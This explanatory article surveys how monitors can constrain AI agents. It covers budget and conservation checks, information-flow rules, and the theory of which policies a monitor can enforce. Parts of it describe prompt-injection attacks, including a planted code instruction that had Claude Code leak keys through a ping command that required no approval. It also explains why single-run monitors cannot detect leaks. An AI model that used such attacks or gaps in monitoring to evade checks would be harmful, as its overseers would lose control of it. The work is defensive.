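# Conservation invariants and information-flow rules for monitoring AI agents

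## What are the two kinds of rule, and what does a monitor see?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again until a task is complete. Agents can buy goods, edit records and send mail. One way to constrain them is to use a monitor, a separate program that checks each action against rules and can block or report it.

The rules come in two kinds, both older than language models. A conservation invariant is an equation or limit on totals that must hold after every action. For example, money spent plus money remaining must equal money allotted. An information-flow rule restricts which sources may influence an action and who may learn from it. A monitor needs different records to check each kind, and an agent can satisfy one while breaking the other.

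### The agent loop and the place of the monitor

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop. A program sends the model the conversation so far and descriptions of the available tools, which are outside functions such as a mail client or a payment service. The model returns either a text answer for the user, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which names a function and gives the arguments to run it with. After a tool call, the program runs the function, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again.

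In this arrangement, the model only produces text. The surrounding program can parse that text as a request, and it decides whether to carry the request out. A monitor operates where the program makes this decision.

The model processes the owner's instructions and whatever the tools have fetched as a single stream of text. This makes prompt injection possible, where an attacker places text in data that the agent will read and the model follows it as if the owner had written it. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails, planted by an attacker with no direct access to the agent, contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address.

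Developers can train models to resist such instructions or filter the incoming text, and both measures reduce successful attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, argues that neither is enough alone, because persistent attackers have repeatedly found ways past them. The paper proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and checking the model's requests against the rules before they reach protected resources. The monitor can then block a prohibited action before it runs, whether the request stems from an attacker, a model error or a misaligned objective.

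A monitor in this position can see the name of the tool, the arguments, the results and any records it has kept of earlier calls, but not the reason for a call. A call to pay 80 dollars into a certain account looks the same whether the owner asked for the payment or a stranger's email did. The monitor needs only a running sum to check whether the payment is affordable, but to tell where the request came from, it needs a record of what the model had read before making the call.

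### A purchasing agent for a small shop

For example, a small shop's owner might hand the purchasing to an agent. The agent may spend up to 500 dollars a week. It keeps a stock ledger, which records how many units of each item are on the shelves, and reads a mailbox that suppliers, customers and anyone else can write to. The owner's software loads the shop's confidential customer list into the conversation when a task requires it, such as matching a complaint to an order. The agent has five tools: read mail, order, pay, send mail and update stock.

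*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into those that retrieve information and those that change something in the environment. Reading mail is retrieval, and the shop's other four tools all change something. The survey also distinguishes prompt injection from malicious data injection, in which the attacker supplies false values but no instructions. Both can reach the shop by email. One email might tell the agent to send out the customer list. Another might be an ordinary-looking invoice with the wrong account number, which a filter would miss if it searched only for suspicious instructions.

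### Totals

A conserved quantity is one that people can move or use up but not copy, so every unit can be accounted for. Money in a bank account and boxes on a shelf are conserved. A budget held in software is conserved only if somebody has built it that way, because a number in a computer's memory is easy to copy. If an agent passes its remaining budget to two helper agents as a plain number, they could each spend the full amount.

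Three different statements about such quantities often go under the name of conservation.

One concerns transfers. If the shop's account holds A dollars and a supplier's holds B, then after a payment of 80 dollars

(A − 80) + (B + 80) = A + B.

The total across both accounts has not changed. It would also stay the same if the payee were a thief, so the equation checks the bookkeeping, not whether the payment was a good idea.

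Another concerns resources that the agent uses up. Here the books track a single allotment:

spent + remaining = 500.

If an agent starts with 500 dollars and the records show 120 dollars spent and 400 remaining, the records total 20 dollars too much. Computing time works the same way, except that no one receives the time the agent uses.

A cap is an inequality, such as spent ≤ 500. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) caps each resource i separately, requiring that the consumption c<sub>i</sub>(t) up to time t not exceed the budget b<sub>i</sub>. Its sample budget allows 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text providers use to meter language models), 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of the loop and 5 dollars of external cost. Exhausting any one of these ends the run.

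Neither the equation nor the cap implies the other. Suppose the agent has spent 620 dollars and the ledger shows −120 remaining. The sum is still 500, so the equation holds, but the agent has overspent. Now suppose it has spent 300 and the ledger shows 100 remaining. The agent is under its cap, but 100 dollars are unaccounted for. A monitor can guarantee both by requiring that the equation hold and that the remainder never fall below zero.

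*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) shows the difference between these properties in working code. Its library, written in the programming language Rust, represents a budget as a value that a program can pass on but not duplicate. The compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or spends it after giving it away. A program may still discard a budget, leaving the money unspent, so Khan claims non-duplication for the library but not conservation. The program applies the spending cap separately, by doing arithmetic before each call to the model.

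Real ledgers need more than two columns. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, whose opening example happens to be a procurement agent with a 500-dollar limit, use six:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

Money in transit is moving from one agent to another. Reserved money is set aside for an action that has not yet run, and quarantined money is held for an action whose outcome nobody has confirmed. Committed money has been spent, and forfeited money has been written off because nobody will ever know what happened to it. On a Wednesday, the shop's columns might show 300 available, 80 reserved and 120 committed, with the others at zero. Unlike the two-column version, this one can record a payment while its outcome is uncertain.

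Tracking totals is a good way to reveal harm that builds up from small steps. Ye and Tan recount a case from late 2025 in which two of the four agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days, and the engineers discovered it only when they received a bill for 47,000 dollars. The system had no budget limit and no live cost monitoring. In the shop, an agent might similarly order paper bags, fail to find a confirmation and order them again. Each order looks reasonable, but a monitor that adds them up will stop the agent when the next order would exceed the 500-dollar limit. The 47,000-dollar bill was not an isolated case, since Khan has collected 63 confirmed overruns from users of 21 agent frameworks and related projects. However, the collection draws on public complaints, and Khan does not offer it as an estimate of how common overruns are.

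### Information

Suppose instead that an email leads the agent to send the customer list to a stranger. The ledger shows 120 dollars spent, 380 remaining and 40 boxes on the shelf both before and after the message goes out, and the customer list is still complete in its file. Copying information leaves the original in place, so no count of what the shop holds can reveal that someone else now has a copy. A cap on the number of emails would not help much either, since one email can carry the whole list.

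*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a real attack of this kind on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An instruction hidden in a code file directed the agent to read secret keys from the developer's machine and then run ping, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. The agent put the keys into the name of the computer to be tested, and the routine lookup of that name delivered them to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but ping was on its list of commands that needed no approval, and a spending limit would not have caught the attack either.

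A rule against such leaks has to be about where information comes from and where it goes. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave the definition that the field still builds on. Information flows from one class of data to another, say from confidential to public, whenever something in the first class affects a value in the second. This can happen without any data being copied. If the agent reorders an item only when a confidential sales figure is low, an outsider who watches the orders learns something about the figure, even though it never appears in a message.

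Flow rules run in two directions. The secrecy direction is about who may learn. Costa and colleagues state it as a condition on each tool call that sends data out: everyone who can read the channel must have permission to read the data. An email that draws on the customer list may therefore go to the owner but not to a supplier. (Noninterference, the strictest form of secrecy, would require that changing a secret changes nothing an outsider can observe, and Costa and colleagues settle for less.)

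The trustworthiness direction, which the security literature calls integrity, is about who may influence the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues permit a consequential tool call only if the call and its arguments derive from trusted sources. This rule depends on an email's source, not its wording, so the agent could not pay an invoice based only on an outsider's email, whether the email contained a hijacking instruction or just a false account number.

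MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) argued for this second direction when military work on computer security had concentrated on secrecy. The report compares threats to a computer system with threats to a person. An attacker with a knife is a direct threat, which a guard can deal with by controlling who comes near. Poison hidden in food is an indirect threat, because the victim does the damage by eating it. To protect against indirect threats, a monitor must know the ultimate source of what it lets through and the path it took. Prompt injection is also an indirect threat, because the agent makes the harmful call itself, with permissions it legitimately holds.

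If a shop adopts only the secrecy rule, an outsider's email cannot get the customer list out, but it can still cause the agent to order thirty unwanted boxes. If the shop adopts only the trustworthiness rule, the agent can still leak the list, but only through a call that no outsider influenced, such as one that follows from a careless request by the owner.

To apply either rule, the monitor attaches labels to data, recording who may read it and how far its source is trusted, and carries them along as the agent computes new data from old. For the shop's five tools, the checks look like this:

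| Tool | Check on totals | Check on information |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Does another call fit the compute budget? | Label outsiders' text as untrusted |
| Order | Does the price fit within what remains of the 500 dollars? | Did untrusted text influence the item, quantity or supplier? |
| Pay | Do spent and remaining still add up to 500, with neither below zero? | Did the account number come from a trusted source? |
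| Send mail | No dollars or stock move | May this recipient read everything the message draws on? |
| Update stock | Does the old count plus deliveries minus sales give the new count? | Did the figures come from a trusted source? |

### Three traditions

The checks on totals come from accounting controls. Italian merchants kept double-entry books, which record every transfer on two sides that must agree, well before Luca Pacioli printed a description in 1494. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper in April 1987 suggesting that computer security research had put the defence establishment's need for confidentiality ahead of businesses' need for integrity. They proposed a policy built on separated duties, well-formed transactions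 and an audit trail.

The checks on information come from information-flow control, which Denning's 1976 paper put in mathematical form. Denning objected that most access controls of the time governed immediate access to a file but did not restrict where its contents might go afterwards.

The monitor goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. The report addressed the threat of a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could run their own programs. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to test completely.

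The model inside an agent is in roughly the same position as Anderson's suspect user, with valid access and unpredictable requests. But a list of permitted accesses doesn't help the shop much, because the owner has allowed the agent to use all five tools. Whether a payment or email is acceptable depends on what the agent has already spent and read, so the monitor itself has to record both.

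## Why can a monitor enforce a spending limit exactly but not the absence of leaks?

A monitor that records what the shop's agent has spent can block every payment that would break the 500-dollar limit and allow all others. It can do this because overspending happens within a single run, meaning one sequence of steps from start to finish. Even a complete record of the agent's actions doesn't let a monitor block every leak and allow everything else, because whether the agent has leaked a secret depends on what it would have done in another run where the secret was different.

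### What a monitor can enforce by watching one run

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program's steps and stopping the program before a step that would break the rule. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. They have only the steps taken so far to go on, whereas compilers and theorem provers examine the program itself and can draw conclusions about every run it might have.

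Schneider defines a security policy P as a test that accepts or rejects, as a whole, the set Π of all runs the agent could produce. The definition is deliberately broad, and Schneider derives three conditions a policy must meet before a monitor of this kind can enforce it.

The monitor has to judge each run on its own, since it has no others to look at. There must therefore be a test p on single runs such that

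P(Π) holds exactly when p(σ) holds for every run σ in Π.

The monitor also cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will make up for it, because the run might end first. If a finite run τ fails the test, every continuation of it must fail too:

not p(τ) ⇒ not p(τσ), for every continuation σ.

Finally, the monitor must reject a bad run after finitely many steps. With σ[..i] standing for the first i steps of σ,

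not p(σ) ⇒ not p(σ[..i]), for some i.

Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties, meaning that any violation is visible at a specific point in a single run. Schneider proved that monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, though not all of them.

Safety properties are easy to combine. Two monitors working side by side enforce both rules, because ruling out more runs never breaks a safety property. The shop's owner can therefore add a rule about stock without rechecking the spending limit.

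### The spending limit as an automaton

Schneider specifies such rules with a security automaton, a machine that reads a run one step at a time and updates its state. If the automaton has no transition for the next step, the monitor stops the program. Each transition consists of a guard, which is a condition on the step and the current state, and an update. The shop's limit needs one variable, *spent*, which starts at 0, and two transitions:

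pay(cost) and spent + cost ≤ 500 → spent := spent + cost

any step other than a payment → no change

Suppose the agent has paid out 200, 150 and 100 dollars, so *spent* is 450. A further payment of 50 dollars satisfies the guard and brings the total to exactly 500. A payment of 80 dollars instead would bring it to 530, so the automaton has no transition for it and the monitor intervenes.

The limit meets Schneider's conditions if the rule is that the running total must never exceed 500. Whether a run complies depends only on the payments in that run. Once the total exceeds 500, the run has broken the rule, even if a refund later brings the total back down. The violation also first occurs at a particular payment. A rule about only the final total would not be a safety property, because a refund could bring a run that had exceeded 500 back into compliance.

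Enforcement is exact when the monitor is sound, meaning it lets no forbidden run through, and transparent, meaning it leaves permitted runs alone. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies gates that approve or refuse an agent's tool calls before they take irreversible effect. Ray proves that such a gate can be exact only for safety properties, and only if its automaton can recognise which histories are still acceptable. One of Ray's examples is a cap c on the total amount transferred to each recipient per day. The gate keeps a counter, spent, for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer of v only if spent + v ≤ c. It refuses an excessive transfer and lets the agent carry on, which Schneider treats as not materially different from stopping the program.

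The guard works because the monitor can read the amount in the call. If the cost is known only after the call, the monitor has to test an upper bound instead. Ray contrasts the cap with a rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients. A breach of that rule is also visible in a single run, but the monitor must rely on a classifier to decide whether a text contains personal information, and the classifier will sometimes be wrong.

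### Promises and deadlines

Suppose the owner also requires that the books eventually be reconciled, meaning that someone compares the ledger with the bank statement. This rule is not a safety property, because the next step in a run could always be a reconciliation, so the monitor can never detect a definite violation.

A deadline changes this, because the 21st payment visibly breaks a rule such as "no more than 20 payments between reconciliations", and a monitor can block that payment with one more counter. But the monitor can't make anyone reconcile the books, and if nobody does, the agent just stops paying. Schneider gives a similar example from online commerce. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except serving that customer, but it cannot make the seller provide the service.

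A deadline set by the clock, such as 5 pm on Friday, is also a safety property, since the breach occurs at a definite moment. But a monitor cannot enforce it, because stopping the agent does not stop the clock. Schneider pointed out this difference between limits in seconds and limits in steps, and Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), developed it into a full characterisation. They separate the steps that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A rule on single runs is then enforceable exactly when it meets three requirements:

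- The empty run satisfies the rule.
- A computer can decide whether the steps so far could still belong to a permitted run.
- Every violation comes about through a step that the monitor can prevent.

Schneider's conditions are only necessary, whereas these are also sufficient.

Basin and colleagues illustrate the difference with two rules. The first forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce it by blocking logins until that time has passed. The second requires a delivery within three time units of a request. No monitor can enforce this rule, because the violation happens when the clock ticks, and a monitor can't stop the clock. In the shop, a monitor could likewise enforce "no payments for a day after the bank reports a fraud", but it could only report breaches of "answer every complaint within a day".

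### Why a leak is not visible in one run

The standard definition of a system without leaks comes from Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. To test this, take any sequence of commands w and delete the commands of group G to get a shorter sequence w′. Let out<sub>u</sub>(w) be what user u sees after the system has processed w. Then G does not interfere with u if

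out<sub>u</sub>(w) = out<sub>u</sub>(w′), for every sequence w.

This is noninterference, the strictest form of secrecy, applied here to commands instead of secret data. The equation compares the run that happened with one that would have happened if the inputs had been different.

For example, let the secret be 1 if the shop is short of cash and 0 if it is not. A supplier can see only whether an email arrives on Friday. Here are three possible agents:

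| Agent | Secret is 0 | Secret is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | No email | No email |
| Selective | No email | Email |
| Regular | Email | Email |

The silent and regular agents reveal nothing, because the supplier sees the same thing whatever the secret is. The selective agent reveals the secret completely. Even when it sends nothing, a supplier who knows how it works can conclude that the shop has enough cash.

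When the secret is 0 and no email goes out, the silent agent and the selective agent produce identical runs. The run reveals the secret only if the selective agent produced it, so a monitor that sees only the run cannot tell whether the secret leaked.

This also shows that no test on single runs can capture noninterference. Such a test would have to pass both runs of the silent agent and both runs of the regular agent, since neither agent leaks. But each of the selective agent's two runs is also a run of one of these agents, so the test would pass them both even though the selective agent leaks.

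Clarkson and Schneider (2009) named requirements of this kind in *Hyperproperties*. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and an agent satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted *sets* of runs, and an agent satisfies it if the set of all its runs is one of those sets. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, and so is a limit on the average response time across all runs, since one slow run does not prove a breach. A requirement is called k-safety if k finite runs are always enough to prove a violation. The spending limit is 1-safety. A rule that no two runs may differ in public output unless they differ in public input is 2-safety, and the selective agent's two runs violate it.

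Removing some of a program's possible runs can't violate a safety property, but it can violate a hyperproperty by creating a leak. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a program chooses arbitrarily whether to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. If someone restricts the program so that it always outputs the secret bit, each remaining run was possible before, but the output now reveals the secret. A monitor that stops some runs can also create a leak, because an attacker may learn something from the fact that a run stopped (Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues, *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, 2022).

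*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI scheduling assistant that may tell colleagues which hours are free but not why the other hours are busy. Suppose the assistant offers different free hours depending on whether a busy hour is an ordinary meeting or a confidential interview. Each offer is allowed on its own, but the pattern of offers reveals why the hour is busy.

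Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any leaks of this kind. A violation requires two runs that disagree, so any run taken alone complies. A monitor that never flags a compliant run therefore never flags anything. This holds however the monitor reaches its decisions, so using a more capable language model as the judge would not help.

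### Enforcing a stricter rule

Many monitors still block leaks. Schneider explains in a footnote that they enforce a different policy that implies the absence of leaks but is not equivalent to it. This policy can be a safety property even though noninterference is not.

Schneider gives a two-state automaton for the rule "no send after file read". In the starting state the program may do anything. Reading a file moves the automaton to the other state, which has no transition for sending a message. In the shop, the agent could no longer send mail once the customer list entered the conversation. No messages would go out after that point, and earlier messages could not depend on the list, provided that nothing in the list influenced the decision to load it.

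Schneider warns that a program may offer many ways of sending, some of them obscure, and that whoever writes the rule must identify them all. The rule would also have to stop the shop's orders and payments, because its suppliers see them.

This rules out much ordinary work. Once the agent has loaded the customer list to match a complaint to an order, it could not reply to the customer, send the owner a summary or reorder paper bags, although these actions need not reveal anything to someone who shouldn't know it. The regular agent from the table would also break the rule if it read the cash figure before sending its usual Friday email. Schneider notes that stricter rules generally have this drawback, and the extreme case is a rule that forbids every run.

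A monitor could try to be more selective by tracking how the secret influences the agent's choices, but Pandey and colleagues argue that it would still reject nearly every disclosure made after the agent has read restricted material. Agent systems therefore tend to adopt weaker guarantees, such as explicit secrecy, which covers data copied into a message but not what the choice of action reveals. *PACE* (2026), a defence that checks agents' tool calls, uses noninterference as a standard for comparison and does not claim to achieve it.

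### Ways round the limit

Schneider's theorem applies to monitors that watch one run and can only stop it. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a more powerful kind, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's steps and insert others. It can hold steps back while responding to the program as if they had run, then carry them all out once the whole sequence is acceptable. It can therefore enforce rules such as "a run that does anything must eventually perform an audit". In the shop, the monitor could queue the agent's payments and release them only after someone reconciles the books.

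Edit automata can enforce every safety property that a computer can check and that the empty run satisfies, along with some rules about what must eventually happen. They depend on the run reaching points where everything so far complies with the rule. If the rule is that the shop must eventually settle every order, the run may never reach such a point, because the agent could always place a new order before settling the last.

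Holding steps back also causes delay and is not always possible. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Similarly, Ray proves that a gate cannot enforce "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm" if it must decide on each irreversible payment when the agent requests it. The gate cannot retract a payment that has gone through, and blocking the payment would also stop an agent that was about to confirm. Edit automata do not help with leaks either, because they too check one run at a time.

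To deal with leaks, a mechanism needs access to more than one run. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a k-safety requirement on one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. A monitor can therefore run two copies of an agent with the same public inputs and different secrets, and require that their public outputs never differ. Any violation occurs at a definite step of the combined run. For the selective agent, that step is when one copy sends its Friday email and the other does not.

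Secure multi-execution also uses several copies, but it prevents the leak instead of looking for a difference. *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) proposed running a program once for each security level. With two levels, the public copy receives default values in place of the secrets, and the confidential copy receives the real data. The copy at each level produces the outputs for that level, as Rafnsson and Sabelfeld describe in *Secure Multi-Execution* (2013). The supplier gets only what the public copy sends, which cannot depend on the secret because that copy never received it.

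If the default value is 0, the selective agent never emails the supplier, whatever the state of the shop's finances. The silent and regular agents behave as before. *Secure Multi-Execution through Static Program Transformation* (Barthe, Crespo and colleagues, 2012) states the general guarantee that the method makes any program noninterfering and preserves the behaviour of programs that were already noninterfering.

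For an AI agent, each additional level would require another full set of model calls. A model that samples its answers at random might also choose different actions in the two copies even when the secret makes no difference. A reply to a customer would come from the copy that never received the customer list, so even a legitimate mention of the customer's order would require the owner to deliberately release that record.

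A monitor can also compare the runs an agent has already produced. In *Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees*, Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2021) explain that such a monitor must in principle store every run it has observed, because any of them might conflict with a future one. Their tool saves space by storing the shared beginnings of runs only once. Preventing a conflict is harder than detecting one. Coenen and colleagues give an enforcement method for a fixed number of runs in parallel, but they show that when runs arrive one after another without limit, the problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm solves every case. They also give algorithms for restricted versions, including requirements that are safety hyperproperties.

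Randomness makes comparing runs harder still. Observational determinism, one definition of secrecy for programs that make random choices, requires that any two runs that look alike to an outsider at the start continue to look alike (Koleini, Clarkson and Micinski, 2013, *A temporal logic of security*). But a language model can break this rule without leaking anything, because it may word the same email differently from one run to the next. Pandey and colleagues therefore propose requiring only that the probabilities of the possible outputs not depend on the secret. Under this rule, two differing runs no longer prove a leak, but a monitor can gather statistical evidence of one by sampling many runs.

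The remaining approach is to prove noninterference from the program before it runs, using information about all possible runs that Schneider's monitors lack. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small programming language for agents and proves a noninterference theorem for it, checked in the proof assistant Lean. The theorem covers the interpreter that calls the model, so the guarantee applies to every agent written in the language. Developers have to write their agents in that language, and the guarantee weakens wherever a program deliberately relaxes a label. Each relaxation affects only one dimension, so trusting outside data more than its source warrants does not weaken the protection of secrets.

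## What does a budget guarantee for money and compute?

An enforced budget limits loss, in whatever unit the budget uses. Enforcement is simple when one agent makes one payment at a time, because the monitor only has to keep a running total. It is harder when several agents share a budget, when an action's price is unknown until it finishes, or when a payment request gets no reply.

### Two runaway loops

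The 47,000-dollar bill is the best-known case of an agent system without a spending limit, but its source is weak. Ye and Tan cite a TechStartups article of 14 November 2025. Goryachev cites the same article in an essay on handoffs between agents and says it reported an account by Teja Kusireddy. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises a post by GetOnStack, the company that ran the agents. GetOnStack was developing a product to prevent such failures, and ZenML warns that the post is partly promotional. The post lists costs of 127, 891, 6,240 and 18,400 dollars for four successive weeks. These add up to 25,658 dollars, a little over half of the 47,000 dollars.

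*AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy Mandiant based on its field work, describes a more recent case. An agent reconciling anomalies in a financial-services company's accounts came across a corrupted empty value. The formatting tool it called failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, at roughly three dollars each, and disrupted live transactions, with no attacker involved. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the report for Help Net Security, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells the incident from that coverage. The company is anonymous, so outsiders cannot check the details.

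An enforced limit of 500 dollars a week would have stopped the accounting agent after about 150 calls. It would have let GetOnStack's agents run through the first week and stopped them during the second.

Khan's catalogue is better evidence that such overruns recur, because every entry quotes a public GitHub issue report. Khan searched the issue trackers of agent frameworks and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Of these, 63 are confirmed incidents, and most of the rest are maintainers' acknowledgements that a limit was missing or users' requests for one. A second person classified the entries independently and largely agreed on which were real incidents (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84, where 1 is perfect). The two agreed much less about the causes (κ = 0.44), so the breakdown by cause is rough. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries.

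The losses in the catalogue are much smaller than in the two famous cases. The largest, reported by a single user, is about 2,150 dollars. Framework developers often fixed a bug within a day or two of hearing about it, but Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before at least one user had paid for it.

### Dividing a budget among agents

An agent can start helpers and give each of them a budget, and the helpers can do the same. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, give a rule that keeps the whole tree of agents within the original limit. What an agent spends itself, plus the budgets it gives to its helpers, must not exceed its own budget. If c<sub>A</sub> is agent A's own spending and B<sub>A</sub> its budget, then

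c<sub>A</sub> + Σ B<sub>h</sub> ≤ B<sub>A</sub>, summing over A's helpers h.

Let T<sub>A</sub> be the total spending of A and every agent below it. The theorem is that T<sub>A</sub> ≤ B<sub>A</sub> for every agent, and the proof works upwards from the bottom of the tree.

An agent with no helpers has T<sub>A</sub> = c<sub>A</sub>, and the rule reduces to c<sub>A</sub> ≤ B<sub>A</sub>, so the claim holds. Now take an agent whose helpers all satisfy the claim, so that T<sub>h</sub> ≤ B<sub>h</sub> for each of them. Then

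T<sub>A</sub> = c<sub>A</sub> + Σ T<sub>h</sub> ≤ c<sub>A</sub> + Σ B<sub>h</sub> ≤ B<sub>A</sub>,

where the last step is the delegation rule. Repeating the argument level by level reaches the agent at the top, so the whole tree spends no more than the original budget.

Suppose the shop's purchasing agent has its 500 dollars and starts a packaging agent, which in turn starts a delivery agent:

| Agent | Budget | Own spending | Given to helper | Rule |
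|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | 500 | 180 | 300 | 180 + 300 = 480 ≤ 500 |
| Packaging | 300 | 190 | 100 | 190 + 100 = 290 ≤ 300 |
| Delivery | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90 ≤ 100 |

The delivery agent spends 90 dollars. The packaging agent and its helper together spend 280, within the packaging agent's 300. All three spend 460 in total, within the shop's 500. The purchasing agent has 20 dollars that it has neither spent nor given away.

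An agent's own usage is easy to leave out of a budget check. In an example from Talluri and colleagues, a coordinating agent may make 100 tool calls and gives its three helpers budgets of 50, 15 and 35. These add up to exactly 100, so the example passes the check. But if the helpers use their full budgets and the coordinator makes one call itself, the total is 101. The formal rule would catch this because it includes the coordinator's own usage, c<sub>A</sub>, but the version of the theorem printed beside the example leaves that term out.

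The budget check needs only the planned tree, so Talluri and colleagues run it before the first model call and reject any plan whose budgets do not add up. An agent's own spending is not known that early, so the monitor must still limit it during the run. The theorem also assumes that every tool call has a fixed cost. If costs vary at random and the developer knows only their average, the guarantee covers only average spending, and an individual run can exceed the budget.

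The proof requires each helper's budget to come out of one parent's budget. But in real systems, two branches of work often end at a shared reviewer. Zhu and Wang point out that if both branches pass on a claim to the same 50 dollars, a reviewer that adds the claims will count 100. Their protocol therefore merges only amounts that it can show to be separate.

Ye and Tan tested a rule of this kind on 50 research topics, with three agents sharing 100,000 tokens. The agents' budgets never added up to more than the total. However, in one run an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens consumed 56,000 before the monitor halted it. The correct allocation did not prevent this because the monitor checked consumption only after each action.

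### Checking after a call or reserving before it

Language model providers report a call's full token count only after the call finishes. A monitor that relies on this count can block the next call but not the one that exceeds the limit. If it allows a call whenever the total so far is below the limit B, and one call can use up to m tokens, the final total can reach almost B + m. For example, if an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens has used 38,000 and its next call uses 18,000, the total is 56,000.

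The alternative is a reservation. Before the call, the monitor sets aside the most that the call could cost, and it refuses the call unless

spent + reserved + m ≤ B.

After the call, the monitor records the amount used and releases the rest of the reservation. If every call uses no more than its reservation, the total cannot exceed the limit. In the example, a monitor that reserved 18,000 tokens would refuse the last call, and the agent would stop at 38,000.

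Khan compared the two approaches on a retry loop with a limit of two cents, running each system 30 times. Five existing systems exceeded the limit every time. Three counted steps instead of money. The other two tracked money but checked after each call, so they let one call exceed the limit before refusing the next. Khan's library, which reserves first, never exceeded the limit. In a similar test with other models, step limits let spending reach almost 14 times the cap. The 30 repetitions were nearly identical because Khan had turned off the models' random sampling, so a separate set of 160 runs with varied sampling is better evidence. In those runs, the library never exceeded a limit or refused a call it should have allowed.

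To reserve the right amount, the monitor needs an upper bound on the cost of a call. It can estimate the length of the input from the text it is about to send, and the caller can set a maximum length for the output. Khan's guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The estimate of the input is never too low.
- The provider respects the maximum output length.
- The provider reports its charges truthfully.
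- Prices do not change during the session.

Reasoning models do not meet the condition on output, because providers also bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit does not cover. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's controls and using reservations as a second layer.

Reserving also ties up money. Khan's default method sets aside four to six times the actual cost. Asking the provider for an exact token count brings the reserved amount close to the actual cost but adds about one to two seconds per call. In a trial with a real agent framework and a five-cent limit, the monitor allowed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18, leaving almost a cent unspent. Without a limit, the 40 tasks would have cost an estimated 7.3 cents.

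### Eight workers and 20 dollars

Suppose the purchasing agent has 20 dollars left, and eight workers run at the same time, each about to place a 20-dollar order for tape. Each worker reads the remaining balance, checks that its order does not exceed it, and then pays. If all eight read the balance before any of them records a payment, all eight checks pass. The workers spend 160 dollars, 140 more than the shop had left.

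None of the workers made an arithmetic error. The balance was correct when each one read it and out of date when each one paid. Checking before the payment is therefore not enough. The check and the reservation must form one atomic step, meaning a step that no other worker can interrupt:

if remaining ≥ 20, then remaining := remaining − 20 and allow the order; otherwise refuse it.

The first worker to reach this step reduces the balance to zero, and the monitor refuses the other seven. The workers can still run in parallel, because only reservations have to happen one at a time.

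Khan reproduced this race with three workers sharing 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units. When the workers checked the budget and recorded their spending in separate steps, all three proceeded in each of the 30 trials and spent 69 units. With a lock around the check and the reservation, the workers never exceeded the limit, but only one proceeded per trial because each reservation was 31 units and two would have needed 62. A worker that retried after the first call finished would have found 37 units available, enough for another reservation.

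Khan's typed-language remedy is meant for cases where programmers forget the lock. The library does not let a program copy a budget, so the program has to split it and give each worker a piece. The Rust compiler rejected all three of Khan's attempts to write the race with the library. When Khan split 60 units three ways, each worker got 20, less than the 31 it needed to reserve, so none ran. With 100 units, each got 33 and all three finished.

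An ordinary counter with a correct lock enforced the limit just as well. The typed version's advantage is that the compiler rejects the incorrect program. Its reach is limited because none of the 21 frameworks and related projects in the catalogue is written in Rust. Khan also does not prove that the compiled program preserves the properties checked in the source code.

### Payments with unknown outcomes

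An atomic reservation prevents the race, but the monitor must also decide when to release the money. This is easy if the payment service confirms or rejects the request, but if no reply arrives, the service may have rejected the payment, completed it or not yet processed it.

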